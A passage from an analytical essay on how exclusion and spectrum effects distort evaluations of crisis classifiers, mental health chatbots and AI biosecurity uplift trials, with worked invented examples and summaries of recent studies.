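Studies can also inflate accuracy by dropping ambiguous results. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies, with a total of 146 patients who were not enrolled consecutively, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the person doing the scan to choose between positive and negative even when the image was unclear. Its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity was 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect, but cannot confirm, that the first two studies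 left out unclear scans.

Some imperfect samples do less damage than this. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, which found that accuracy varied significantly with prevalence in about one in three. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* cites another review, in which studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls exaggerated accuracy the most. These studies inflated the diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of sensitivity and specificity, 4.9-fold, but the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Other studies that recruited cases and controls separately gave similar results to studies that followed a single group of patients.

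### The dispute over the name

The dipstick study defines spectrum bias as a difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity between patients with different forms of a disease. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, object that this difference is a fact about the test, and not a bias if researchers analyze it properly. They recommend the term *spectrum effect*, which Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer, and ask researchers to report accuracy separately for each subgroup. Bias arises when researchers ignore the variation and apply one overall figure to a different mix of patients.

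The distinction between a spectrum effect and a spectrum bias is useful because it separates a property of the test from a mistake in using its results. A crisis classifier that detects direct statements better than hints has a spectrum effect, which better engineering might reduce but probably won't remove. A developer who tests it only on direct statements and publishes the result as its sensitivity for all users introduces a spectrum bias. Publishing separate sensitivities for direct statements and hints would avoid the bias without improving the classifier.

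Stratified reporting requires enough people in each stratum for a precise estimate, as Mulherin and Miller acknowledge. The dipstick study had 259 patients in its low-probability group, but few of them can have had an infection, and only infected patients count toward the sensitivity estimate.

### An invented crisis classifier

Prevalence and spectrum both change when a classifier goes into use, and an example with invented numbers can separate their effects. A developer tests a classifier that flags users in crisis. Half of the test conversations are clear cases, in which the user says outright that they want to die, and half are clear non-cases, such as requests for recipes. Sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 99.5%, so 99.5% of the flags in the test are correct.

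After release, 1 conversation in 1,000 is a case. In 70% of these cases, the user only hints at the crisis, and the classifier detects half of such veiled cases. Another 10% of non-cases are borderline, for example because the user is quoting song lyrics about death, and the classifier correctly leaves 90% of these alone. It handles clear conversations as well as it did in the test. Its accuracy in use is therefore:

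sensitivity = 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%

specificity = 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.55%

The table applies both sets of figures to a million conversations, of which 1,000 are cases.

| Per million conversations (invented numbers) | If the test's accuracy held in use | With veiled and borderline conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 950 | 635 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 365 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 14,486 |
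| Positive predictive value | 16.0% | 4.2% |

Prevalence alone lowers the predictive value from 99.5% to 16%, which anyone can predict from the published results and a rough estimate of how common crises are. The change in spectrum lowers it further, to about 4%, and predicting that requires knowing how the classifier handles the conversations that the test left out. A clinical team that planned for six alerts per real case would receive about 24.

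The borderline non-cases alone would lower the predictive value from 16% to 6.2%, while the veiled cases alone would lower it to 11.3%. Most of the extra false alarms therefore come from harmless conversations that resemble a crisis. But 350 of the 365 missed users are people who hinted at a crisis, and they matter most for a safety claim.

Negative predictive value stays above 99.9% in both columns despite these missed users, because almost every unflagged conversation is harmless. A developer could truthfully say that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations involves a crisis, even if the classifier misses more than a third of all crises.

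The example assumes a severe spectrum effect. The classifier's diagnostic odds ratio falls about 32-fold between the test and actual use. The estimate from medicine is a 4.9-fold drop, though its confidence interval is wide enough to include 32. Whether real classifiers perform this badly depends on how well they recognize hints and how many users hint.

### Classifiers on ambiguous language

Some older moderation systems have a gap at least this wide. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic moderation tool on the streaming platform Twitch. AutoMod's recall for hateful messages was 22% overall, but only 6% and 7% on two datasets of implicit hate, which conveys contempt without obvious slurs.

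Language models understand context better, but *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that they also struggled with implicit expressions of suicidal thoughts, though they could handle explicit ones. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) gives "The world would be better off without me" as an example of an implicit statement. It proposes reporting a "robustness gap", the difference in performance between explicit and implicit messages, which is much the kind of stratified result that Mulherin and Miller asked for.

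Unclear categories, like unclear messages, make classification harder. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that performance was less stable on labels with ambiguous definitions, such as "conflictual". In a moderation dataset from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 caught only 35% of the items labeled as graphic violence. This low recall alone does not show that ambiguity was the cause, since the model may have applied a different definition from the labelers.

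*Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from CRADLE-Dialogue, a benchmark of 600 conversations that GPT-5 created from Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals labeled the conversations turn by turn, marking an "Alert" at the first ambiguous sign of a crisis and a "Confirm" once a specific crisis, such as self-harm or domestic violence, became explicit.

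Byun and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a single number out of 100. The table gives the scores for whole conversations, with and without the ambiguous Alerts.

| Model | Explicit crises only | Ambiguous signs included |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.1 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9 | 68.6 |

Leaving out the ambiguous signs raises each model's score by five or six points. The difference is moderate partly because the benchmark has more than twice as many explicit labels as ambiguous ones. When the models also had to find the exact turn, their scores fell to between 49 and 57, but that task is harder even when the language is clear.

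The models missed some signs of crisis and flagged others too early. When a user wrote that they were "officially 100 days clean today", the clinicians marked a sign of past crisis, but all six models shown for that example missed it. When another user mentioned bandages and cuts but hadn't yet said how the cuts happened, five of the six labelled the conversation as self-harm too early. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on turns with a crisis label was between 0.51 and 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the right answer may be unclear for the most ambiguous conversations.

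Surrounding text can also make a statement harder to recognize. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They gave the same classification task to 49 language models and eight clinicians. The models' performance declined as the conversations grew longer, but the clinicians' did not. The content of the conversation also affected the models, with adversarial context causing the largest drop.

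Despite the decline, eight of the nine proprietary models outperformed the clinicians after 200 turns, and newer models did better than older ones. Restating the instructions brought the models almost back to their original level in therapy conversations. But a test on short exchanges would overstate how well the same model performs in long ones.

### The Sona study

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) studies a system that alerts clinicians when a user of Sona, a generative AI chatbot for mental wellbeing, may be suicidal. The researchers recruited American adults through online research panels. In the first phase, 624 people answered the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that includes an item about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Eighty-one of them (13%) reported such thoughts.

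The second phase added a classifier, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, that read the transcript after each conversation and alerted the clinicians to any evidence of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. Glasner and colleagues expected few such disclosures in a general sample, so they admitted only people who scored above 5 on the PHQ-9 or on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire. Of the 650 people who completed the screening, 133 (20.5%) reported suicidal thoughts. Over 30 days, conversations triggered 50 alerts.

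Researchers call this kind of selection *enrichment*. It is a sensible way to study a rare event, but it changes the classifier's accuracy in the sample.

| Measure | Likely change in an enriched sample | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Higher | Cases tend to be more severe, and so easier to recognize |
| Specificity | Lower | Non-cases have depression or anxiety, and sound more like cases |
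| Positive predictive value | Usually higher | A larger share of the sample are cases |
| Negative predictive value | Usually lower | There are more cases to miss |

The changes in sensitivity and specificity follow the pattern in the first simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, but are less certain for a chatbot because a severely ill person may hide suicidal thoughts. The effect of prevalence is easier to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both phases. If the share of cases rises from 13% to 20.5%, the positive predictive value rises from 73% to 82%, and the negative predictive value falls from 98.5% to 97.4%. A fall in specificity from 95% to about 91% would cancel the gain in positive predictive value.

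Whether enrichment makes the sample less realistic depends on the target population. People who seek out a mental health chatbot may have more symptoms than people on a research panel, so participants in the second phase could resemble Sona's eventual users more closely than those in the first. Glasner and colleagues recommend repeating the study among people seeking care. Researchers running trials of therapy chatbots face a similar choice about whom to enroll.

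The study's accuracy figures come from CRADLE-Dialogue, so enrichment did not affect them. The classifier flagged all 58 conversations in which clinicians had found ongoing active suicidal thoughts and left 307 of 309 negative conversations unflagged. Its sensitivity was 100% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%) and its specificity was 99.4% (97.7% to 99.8%).

The negative conversations were what Glasner and colleagues call "strict" negatives, with neither a confirmed ongoing crisis nor an ambiguous sign of one. About 233 of the benchmark's 600 conversations were therefore in neither the positive nor the negative group. Some of these involve ongoing passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, which the classifier is supposed to flag and which are more common in the benchmark than active ones. Others contain only a vague warning or a different kind of crisis. The result is good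 evidence that the classifier recognizes explicit suicidal intent, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the excluded conversations.

Sona's design may make those conversations less common in actual use. The chatbot is instructed to ask the user directly about safety when several indirect warning signs occur together. If the user answers honestly, a veiled case becomes explicit before the classifier reads the transcript. A benchmark cannot reproduce this effect when its conversations are fixed.

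Clinicians also searched participants' real conversations for suicidal thoughts that the system had missed, and found no further active cases that required an alert. But they read only the conversations of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire or triggered an alert in conversation. That left out 478 of the 650 participants, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many disclosures the classifier missed. The classifier and the review could both have missed a person who denied suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire and only hinted at them to the chatbot. Participants knew that reporting such thoughts might lead to a call from a clinician, which gave some of them a reason to deny having any.

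## High-risk users in AI evaluations

Glasner and colleagues sought out people with suicidal thoughts for their study of Sona. Many other researchers who test mental health chatbots exclude the applicants at highest risk. Two trials published in 2025, of the chatbots Woebot and Therabot, show how researchers do this and how much a result can depend on the safeguards around a chatbot.

### The Woebot trial

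The chatbot Woebot guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, such as identifying a negative thought and questioning it. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared a scripted version with one in which a language model wrote some of the replies. They randomly assigned 79 American adults to the scripted version and 81 to the generative one for two weeks. Woebot's maker, Woebot Health, funded the trial and employed all 15 researchers.

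Participants had to be at least 18, live in the United States, read and write English, own a smartphone and be new to Woebot. The team excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or an intention to act, and anyone who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. People who had suicidal thoughts without a plan or intention could take part.

During the trial, a classifier acted as a second filter, checking everything that participants typed for clear intent to harm themselves or others, or mention of a recent act. If it flagged a message, the software withheld that message from the language model and offered the participant a list of helplines. At least 17 of the 81 people in the generative group triggered the classifier, even though they had passed the screening. Some of these flags may have been false alarms.

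After the trial, two members of the team checked each of the 2,207 generated replies. None gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. There were no serious adverse events. But a reply could pass all four checks and still be poor. When a participant mentioned being hungover, the chatbot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

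The classifier is part of the product and would still protect users after a release, but the screening questions were part of the trial, and a public version would lack them unless the company added them to sign-up. Without them, far more people who have a plan or intend to act would use the product, and the trial provides almost no evidence about how many of their messages the classifier would miss.

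### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. Unlike the Woebot team, its developers recruited people because they had symptoms. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the 210 adults in the trial had self-reported, clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. For four weeks, 106 received daily prompts to use Therabot, and they kept access for another four. The other 104 waited eight weeks for access. After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group.

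The trial's registration record, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, excludes "individuals currently being treated for active suicidality", bipolar disorder (type I or II) and active psychosis. Read literally, this rule admits people who have the same conditions but aren't being treated for them. The researchers probably applied it more broadly, since the record also says they measured suicidality with the Columbia scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior. How they applied the rule could matter, because almost 75% of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

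Staff supervised the participants closely and reviewed their conversations. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts or other high-risk content, it displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. A summary by C4TBH, Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as those giving medical advice.

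There were about 14 interventions and 12 corrections per 100 people given the chatbot, although some participants may have needed help more than once. Problems look much rarer when counted by message, because users sent an average of 260 messages each. Staff corrected Therabot about once every 2,000 messages.

The interventions also show that screening people on the first day does not keep suicidal thoughts out of a trial, because such thoughts come and go and some applicants conceal them. Since staff stepped in when they saw a problem, the trial measured the safety of Therabot under staff supervision, much as RALES tested spironolactone together with regular blood tests. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI system was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own, and that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly immediately.

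### Screening in other trials and in meta-analyses

Other teams have used different exclusion criteria. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, a trial protocol, uses Woebot's rule about suicidal plans, intentions and recent attempts. It also excludes teenagers who have ever been diagnosed with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, and requires a family member who can help plan for safety if suicidal thoughts arise. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), a study of 26 university students, excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9, which indicates fairly severe depression, whereas Therabot's developers wanted participants with depression.

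*Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2022), a trial of the Chinese chatbot Emohaa, is one of the few studies to report how many people it excluded because of suicide risk. Of 301 volunteers who met the basic criteria, the researchers excluded 16 (5.3%) whose PHQ-9 answers indicated this risk, and referred them for professional help.

Not all evaluations screen participants this way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial of a general-purpose chatbot, lists only two entry criteria, being over 18 and being fluent in English. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 completed the study.

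A meta-analysis calculates a weighted average of the results of many trials, so if every trial excludes people at risk of suicide, the average excludes them too. Pooling ten trials of equal size can make the confidence interval about a third as wide as a single trial's, but the estimate still describes the same restricted population.

Meta-analysts can also add exclusions. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 meta-analysis of chatbots for depression and anxiety, leaves out people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders, in which it includes schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. This rule would keep even a careful trial in one of these groups out of the pooled estimate. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* leaves out chatbots designed for bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or psychosis because it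 covers chatbots for depression. Its exclusion criteria don't mention suicide risk, but any screening in the individual trials still limits whom its results cover.

### People in crisis who use ChatGPT

General-purpose chatbots do not screen out high-risk users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

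| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These shares are small, but ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gives no new estimates of the shares. If the shares have stayed the same, at least 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and at least 630,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in both groups, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

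OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and searching ChatGPT's traffic for matching conversations. The company says the results are from an initial analysis and may change materially. Because these signs are so rare, false alarms could outnumber correct flags.

Suppose the system flags 0.15% of all users, and consider two sets of invented error rates. If it detects 80% of the users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, the true share is about 0.06%, and two thirds of the flags are wrong. If it detects half of these users and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, the true share is about 0.28%. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the detection rate nor the false-flag rate, so 0.15% is best read as a rough indication of the true share.

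The definition of high risk affects the estimated size of the excluded group even more than the error rates do. In the first phase of the Sona study, 13% of participants reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, almost 90 times OpenAI's figure. The questionnaire covers any such thoughts over the past two weeks, while OpenAI counted only users who had explicitly revealed a possible suicidal plan or intention to ChatGPT in a single week. Estimating the size of the excluded group therefore requires a definition that matches the trial's exclusion rule.

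A group this small has little effect on the overall harm rate, even if many of its members are harmed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ChatGPT harms 20% of users who show signs of suicidal planning each week and 0.2% of its other users. The overall rate would be 0.23%, close to the rate for other users, yet 270,000 of the 1.35 million people at highest risk would be harmed each week. A developer who wants to protect this group needs to measure its harm rate separately.

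Dropping the exclusion rule would not be enough to measure that rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that prevalence, a random sample of 981 users would include one or two such people, and finding 100 would require a sample of almost 67,000. Researchers have to recruit high-risk users deliberately or study them in some other way.

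### The same answers, scored for different users

Researchers can study the effect of vulnerability without putting anyone at risk by inventing the users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tested whether an answer that seems safe in general is also safe for a particular person. They used questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without a gym and whether to pay off debt or invest. A language model wrote the questions from Reddit posts, and the researchers selected six for each of eight themes.

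People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising then described imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers chose three of these clients for each theme and level of vulnerability and recorded 14 facts about each client, including age, income, health and family situation.

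GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the clients. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate warnings. It scored each answer once for a generic user and again for each client, using that client's profile. The table shows the average scores.

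| Subject and model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

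For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). All three models showed the same pattern in both subjects. For clients with low vulnerability, the generic score was slightly too low.

One example, which closely resembles what happened with Tessa, involves an imaginary client, a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. Asked how to lose weight without a gym, a model recommended a consistent calorie deficit, weekly weighing and regular waist measurements. It advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end, after the instructions most likely to trigger a relapse.

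The published finance example is less convincing. In it, a delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues criticize the answer for suggesting that he put the money in a savings account, where it would earn far less than the debt costs him. But the answer suggested keeping it there while he decided, and its next step was to pay off any debt with an interest rate above about 7 or 8%.

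Real users often mention their circumstances, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which the question itself contained one, three or five facts about the client. For each theme, they asked 10 professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice and 100 regular users of language models which facts they would be most likely to mention, then added the facts in each order. The two groups' top five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance, and the choice between them made no significant difference to the scores.

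For highly vulnerable clients, adding facts narrowed the gap between the two ways of scoring but did not close it. With the five most relevant facts included, the gap shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. Kempermann and colleagues call the impact of disclosure minimal, which understates a reduction of half or more in finance and over a third in health. The reported gaps also appear to be averages of absolute differences, in which positive and negative differences can't cancel out, so part of the remaining gap may be random disagreement between two scorings of the same answer.

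Part of the original two-point drop may come from the judge's instructions. When the judge could see the user's profile, its prompt allowed it to score an answer one point lower than the other scoring rules implied if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user had low vulnerability. Even if the judge always took off the full point, a drop of 0.8 to 1.2 points would remain. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size, as the researchers caution. They did not check the judge's scores against human experts' scores.

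The professionals had to describe in each profile the risks that unsafe advice posed to the client, so the study shows that generic advice can be unsafe for some plausible people, but not how common such people are. It also covers only single replies from models released in 2025. A chatbot that asks about the user's situation before giving advice, or remembers it from earlier conversations, could give safer advice.

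### The ethics of exclusion

Researchers have good reasons to be cautious with real people. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), a study of therapy exercises led by a robot in the participants' homes, the team excluded people at current risk of suicide. It explained that automated help at home would be inappropriate for some people without more direct clinical support. The full argument for excluding people in crisis can be set out in steps:

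1. Researchers should not expose participants to a serious risk unless the expected benefits and the safeguards justify it.
2. An untested chatbot could make a crisis worse, and some of the possible harm is irreversible.
3. Better help exists, and researchers who identify someone in crisis can refer them to it.
4. Researchers can find out whether the chatbot helps other people without enrolling anyone in crisis.
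5. Researchers should therefore exclude people in crisis and refer them to better help.

The Tessa and Emohaa teams both did this. The case for exclusion is stronger in a randomized trial with a waiting list, because half of the participants receive nothing from the study for weeks. It would be very hard to justify telling a person with a suicide plan to wait eight weeks. Some people in an acute crisis may also be unable to give informed consent.

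The assumption that better help is available is more doubtful. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, told Dartmouth that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A crisis line can answer at once, but it does not replace months of treatment. Even people who have a therapist may not confide in them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. One case cannot establish what effect the chatbot had, but it shows that screening and referral depend on people disclosing suicidal thoughts, which some will do only to a chatbot.

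Critics of exclusion can reply that people in crisis will use the product anyway, but this applies only to products available outside the study. Woebot's generative version was not, so excluding people from the trial kept them from using it. People excluded from a study of ChatGPT can still use it, so excluding them doesn't protect them and only prevents researchers from learning what happens when they use it.

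When a product is already in wide use, an ethics committee should consider how much danger the study adds to what the person would face without it. Watching how people already use a chatbot, with their consent and with a clinician on call, may well make them safer. This reasoning does not justify recruiting people in crisis who have never used a chatbot and giving them an untested one. Researchers also still have a duty to help once they know that someone is in danger.

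The reply also doesn't affect the fourth step, because a trial that excludes people in crisis can still produce useful results. But a company would be wrong to cite that trial as evidence that its product is safe for everyone. Once the company opens its chatbot to the public, the people the researchers turned away can use it too, usually without the referral or supervision that researchers provide.

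### Supervised trials, simulated users and logs

The most direct way to study high-risk people is a trial with clinical supervision, like the Sona study. In *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*, a team in Warsaw offered patients on a psychiatric ward sessions with a virtual therapist called Terabot, which is unrelated to Dartmouth's Therabot.

The Warsaw study includes a diagnosis that most chatbot trials exclude, but it does not cover people in an acute psychotic episode. The ward admits patients who are stable and in partial or complete remission, and gives them a full program of therapy. Someone alone at home and beginning to lose touch with reality could respond very differently to the same chatbot.

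Supervision also hides some of the harm that would occur without it, because staff interrupt bad conversations. Researchers can partly make up for this by reporting every intervention, as the Therabot team did. The team's count of 15 interventions is a better guide to unsupervised use than a count of injuries, although nobody knows how many of those situations would have ended badly.

Researchers can use simulated users to test situations that would be too dangerous for real participants. Before their trial, the Woebot team had testers act out 42 invented characters, each with a mental health history and a set of negative thoughts, and found no violations of the chatbot's rules. A newer, much larger study, described in International Business Times' *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk* (2026), used more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in severe mental health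 crises and found that chatbots had improved but still had significant gaps.

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations of this kind. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. On a similar set about other mental health problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these results don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The right answer is also uncertain in some cases, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

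*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used a script to simulate a user who discloses suicidal thoughts and then declines a suggestion to seek help. The researchers gave every chatbot the same script, at three levels of severity, and recorded, among other things, whether the chatbot recommended help again. Because the script was identical, differences in the replies reflect differences between the chatbots. But a fixed script cannot show a user who becomes angry, stops typing or changes their mind in response to the chatbot.

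The study also shows that exclusions can arise without human participants. The researchers left 407 replies out of their content analysis because they contained no visible text. Most were empty because the chatbot had reached its output limit. Leaving them out was sensible if they were a side effect of the test settings, but if real users sometimes receive an empty reply after disclosing suicidal thoughts, these replies are among the most important in the study.

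A simulation's realism also depends on how well its author understands people in crisis. A simulated user may state the problem more clearly than a frightened person would. Bean and colleagues found that simulated users did not predict how real people would fare with medical chatbots. Simulations also cannot show whether a conversation led someone to call a friend, fall asleep or hurt themselves.

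Evaluating logs of real conversations solves the problem of realism. OpenAI used ChatGPT's traffic to estimate that its October 2025 update had reduced substandard replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The announcement does not give the rate of such replies before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can turn the improvement into a harm rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

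Finding the relevant conversations in a log requires a classifier, which will miss some of the people who only hint at what they are going through. A log also ends when the user closes the chat, so if someone stops writing after a disturbing reply, researchers cannot tell whether that person found help, lost interest or came to harm. To find out, they would need to follow up with the user, which requires permission and a plan for responding to bad news.

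Researchers outside the companies also have difficulty getting access to users' conversations. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that users could donate them, but warn that the donors may not be representative. A person who is hiding suicidal thoughts from their family has more reason than most to refuse when a researcher asks to read their chats. Kempermann and colleagues also point to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 40 could apply to a chatbot if regulators classified it as one of these, and researchers would then not have to rely on volunteers.

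## Adversaries as an excluded group

With enough supervision, researchers can study people in crisis who agree to take part, but they cannot do the same with *adversaries*, people who deliberately try to use an AI system to cause harm. Someone planning an attack has strong reason to hide it from researchers, and no ethics committee would approve a study that might help them succeed. Researchers also cannot randomly assign participants a real intent to kill people. Evaluators therefore recruit stand-ins and try to infer what a real attacker could do.

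Much of the evidence on stand-ins comes from uplift trials in biology, which test whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Participants attempt safe laboratory tasks, answer difficult questions or write plans that nobody carries out. The comparison group usually has only the internet.

### Who stands in for an attacker

Many stand-ins for adversaries are students, and others are whoever the researchers can recruit. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with access to AI and one of the five without it completed a harmless task on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, a difference too small to be meaningful in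 groups of five.

Some evaluators hire experts instead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists earlier trials, including OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. Trials with experts can show what AI adds for someone who already has training. But a researcher writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

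Evaluations can also use stand-ins for attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports a trial in which 527 people wrote attack plans in the role of an invented attacker. The researchers gave each of them a target, a one-page life history and a budget, which was $7,500 in most scenarios. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The model raised scores enough to meet the researchers' threshold for material uplift only in the radiological scenario.

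Matching an attacker's background on paper doesn't give a participant the attacker's motive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance, and suggests pay that matches participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Pay can motivate participants for a few hours or weeks, but it is less likely to reproduce years of obsession or a willingness to steal equipment. The bias could also run the other way, since a student who turns up on time and follows instructions may be more capable than many would-be attackers.

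Researchers also choose how much stand-ins may know. In the biology part of the 527-person trial, participants needed at least one college course in microbiology or a related subject. They could not have finished a biology degree, though they could be studying for one. The researchers excluded people with less coursework because they thought those people could not act on a model's advice. This assumption becomes less reliable as models get better at explaining things.

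They excluded people above the ceiling for two reasons. The first was that experts can already plan an attack without AI, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This seems mistaken, because a fair comparison would put experts in both groups. Their existing knowledge would raise both sets of scores and more likely shrink the difference than inflate it. The second, better reason was that company safety policies mostly concern whether AI newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. OpenAI's policy, for example, refers to "novice actors". A trial designed to answer that question provides little evidence about trained microbiologists.

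### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people in the Boston area worked alone on five tasks that together model a procedure used in virology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

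Participants had to be adults with sufficient English, available for the whole study, and with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The team excluded anyone who could not complete the safety training, or who refused random assignment or refused to follow the laboratory's safety rules or the study's rules. Any responsible laboratory would have to make these exclusions, but willingness to follow rules is one of the ways participants are most likely to differ from attackers. The study rules also barred participants from asking other people for help and from reading up on the tasks at home, both of which a real attacker could do.

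Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI badly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

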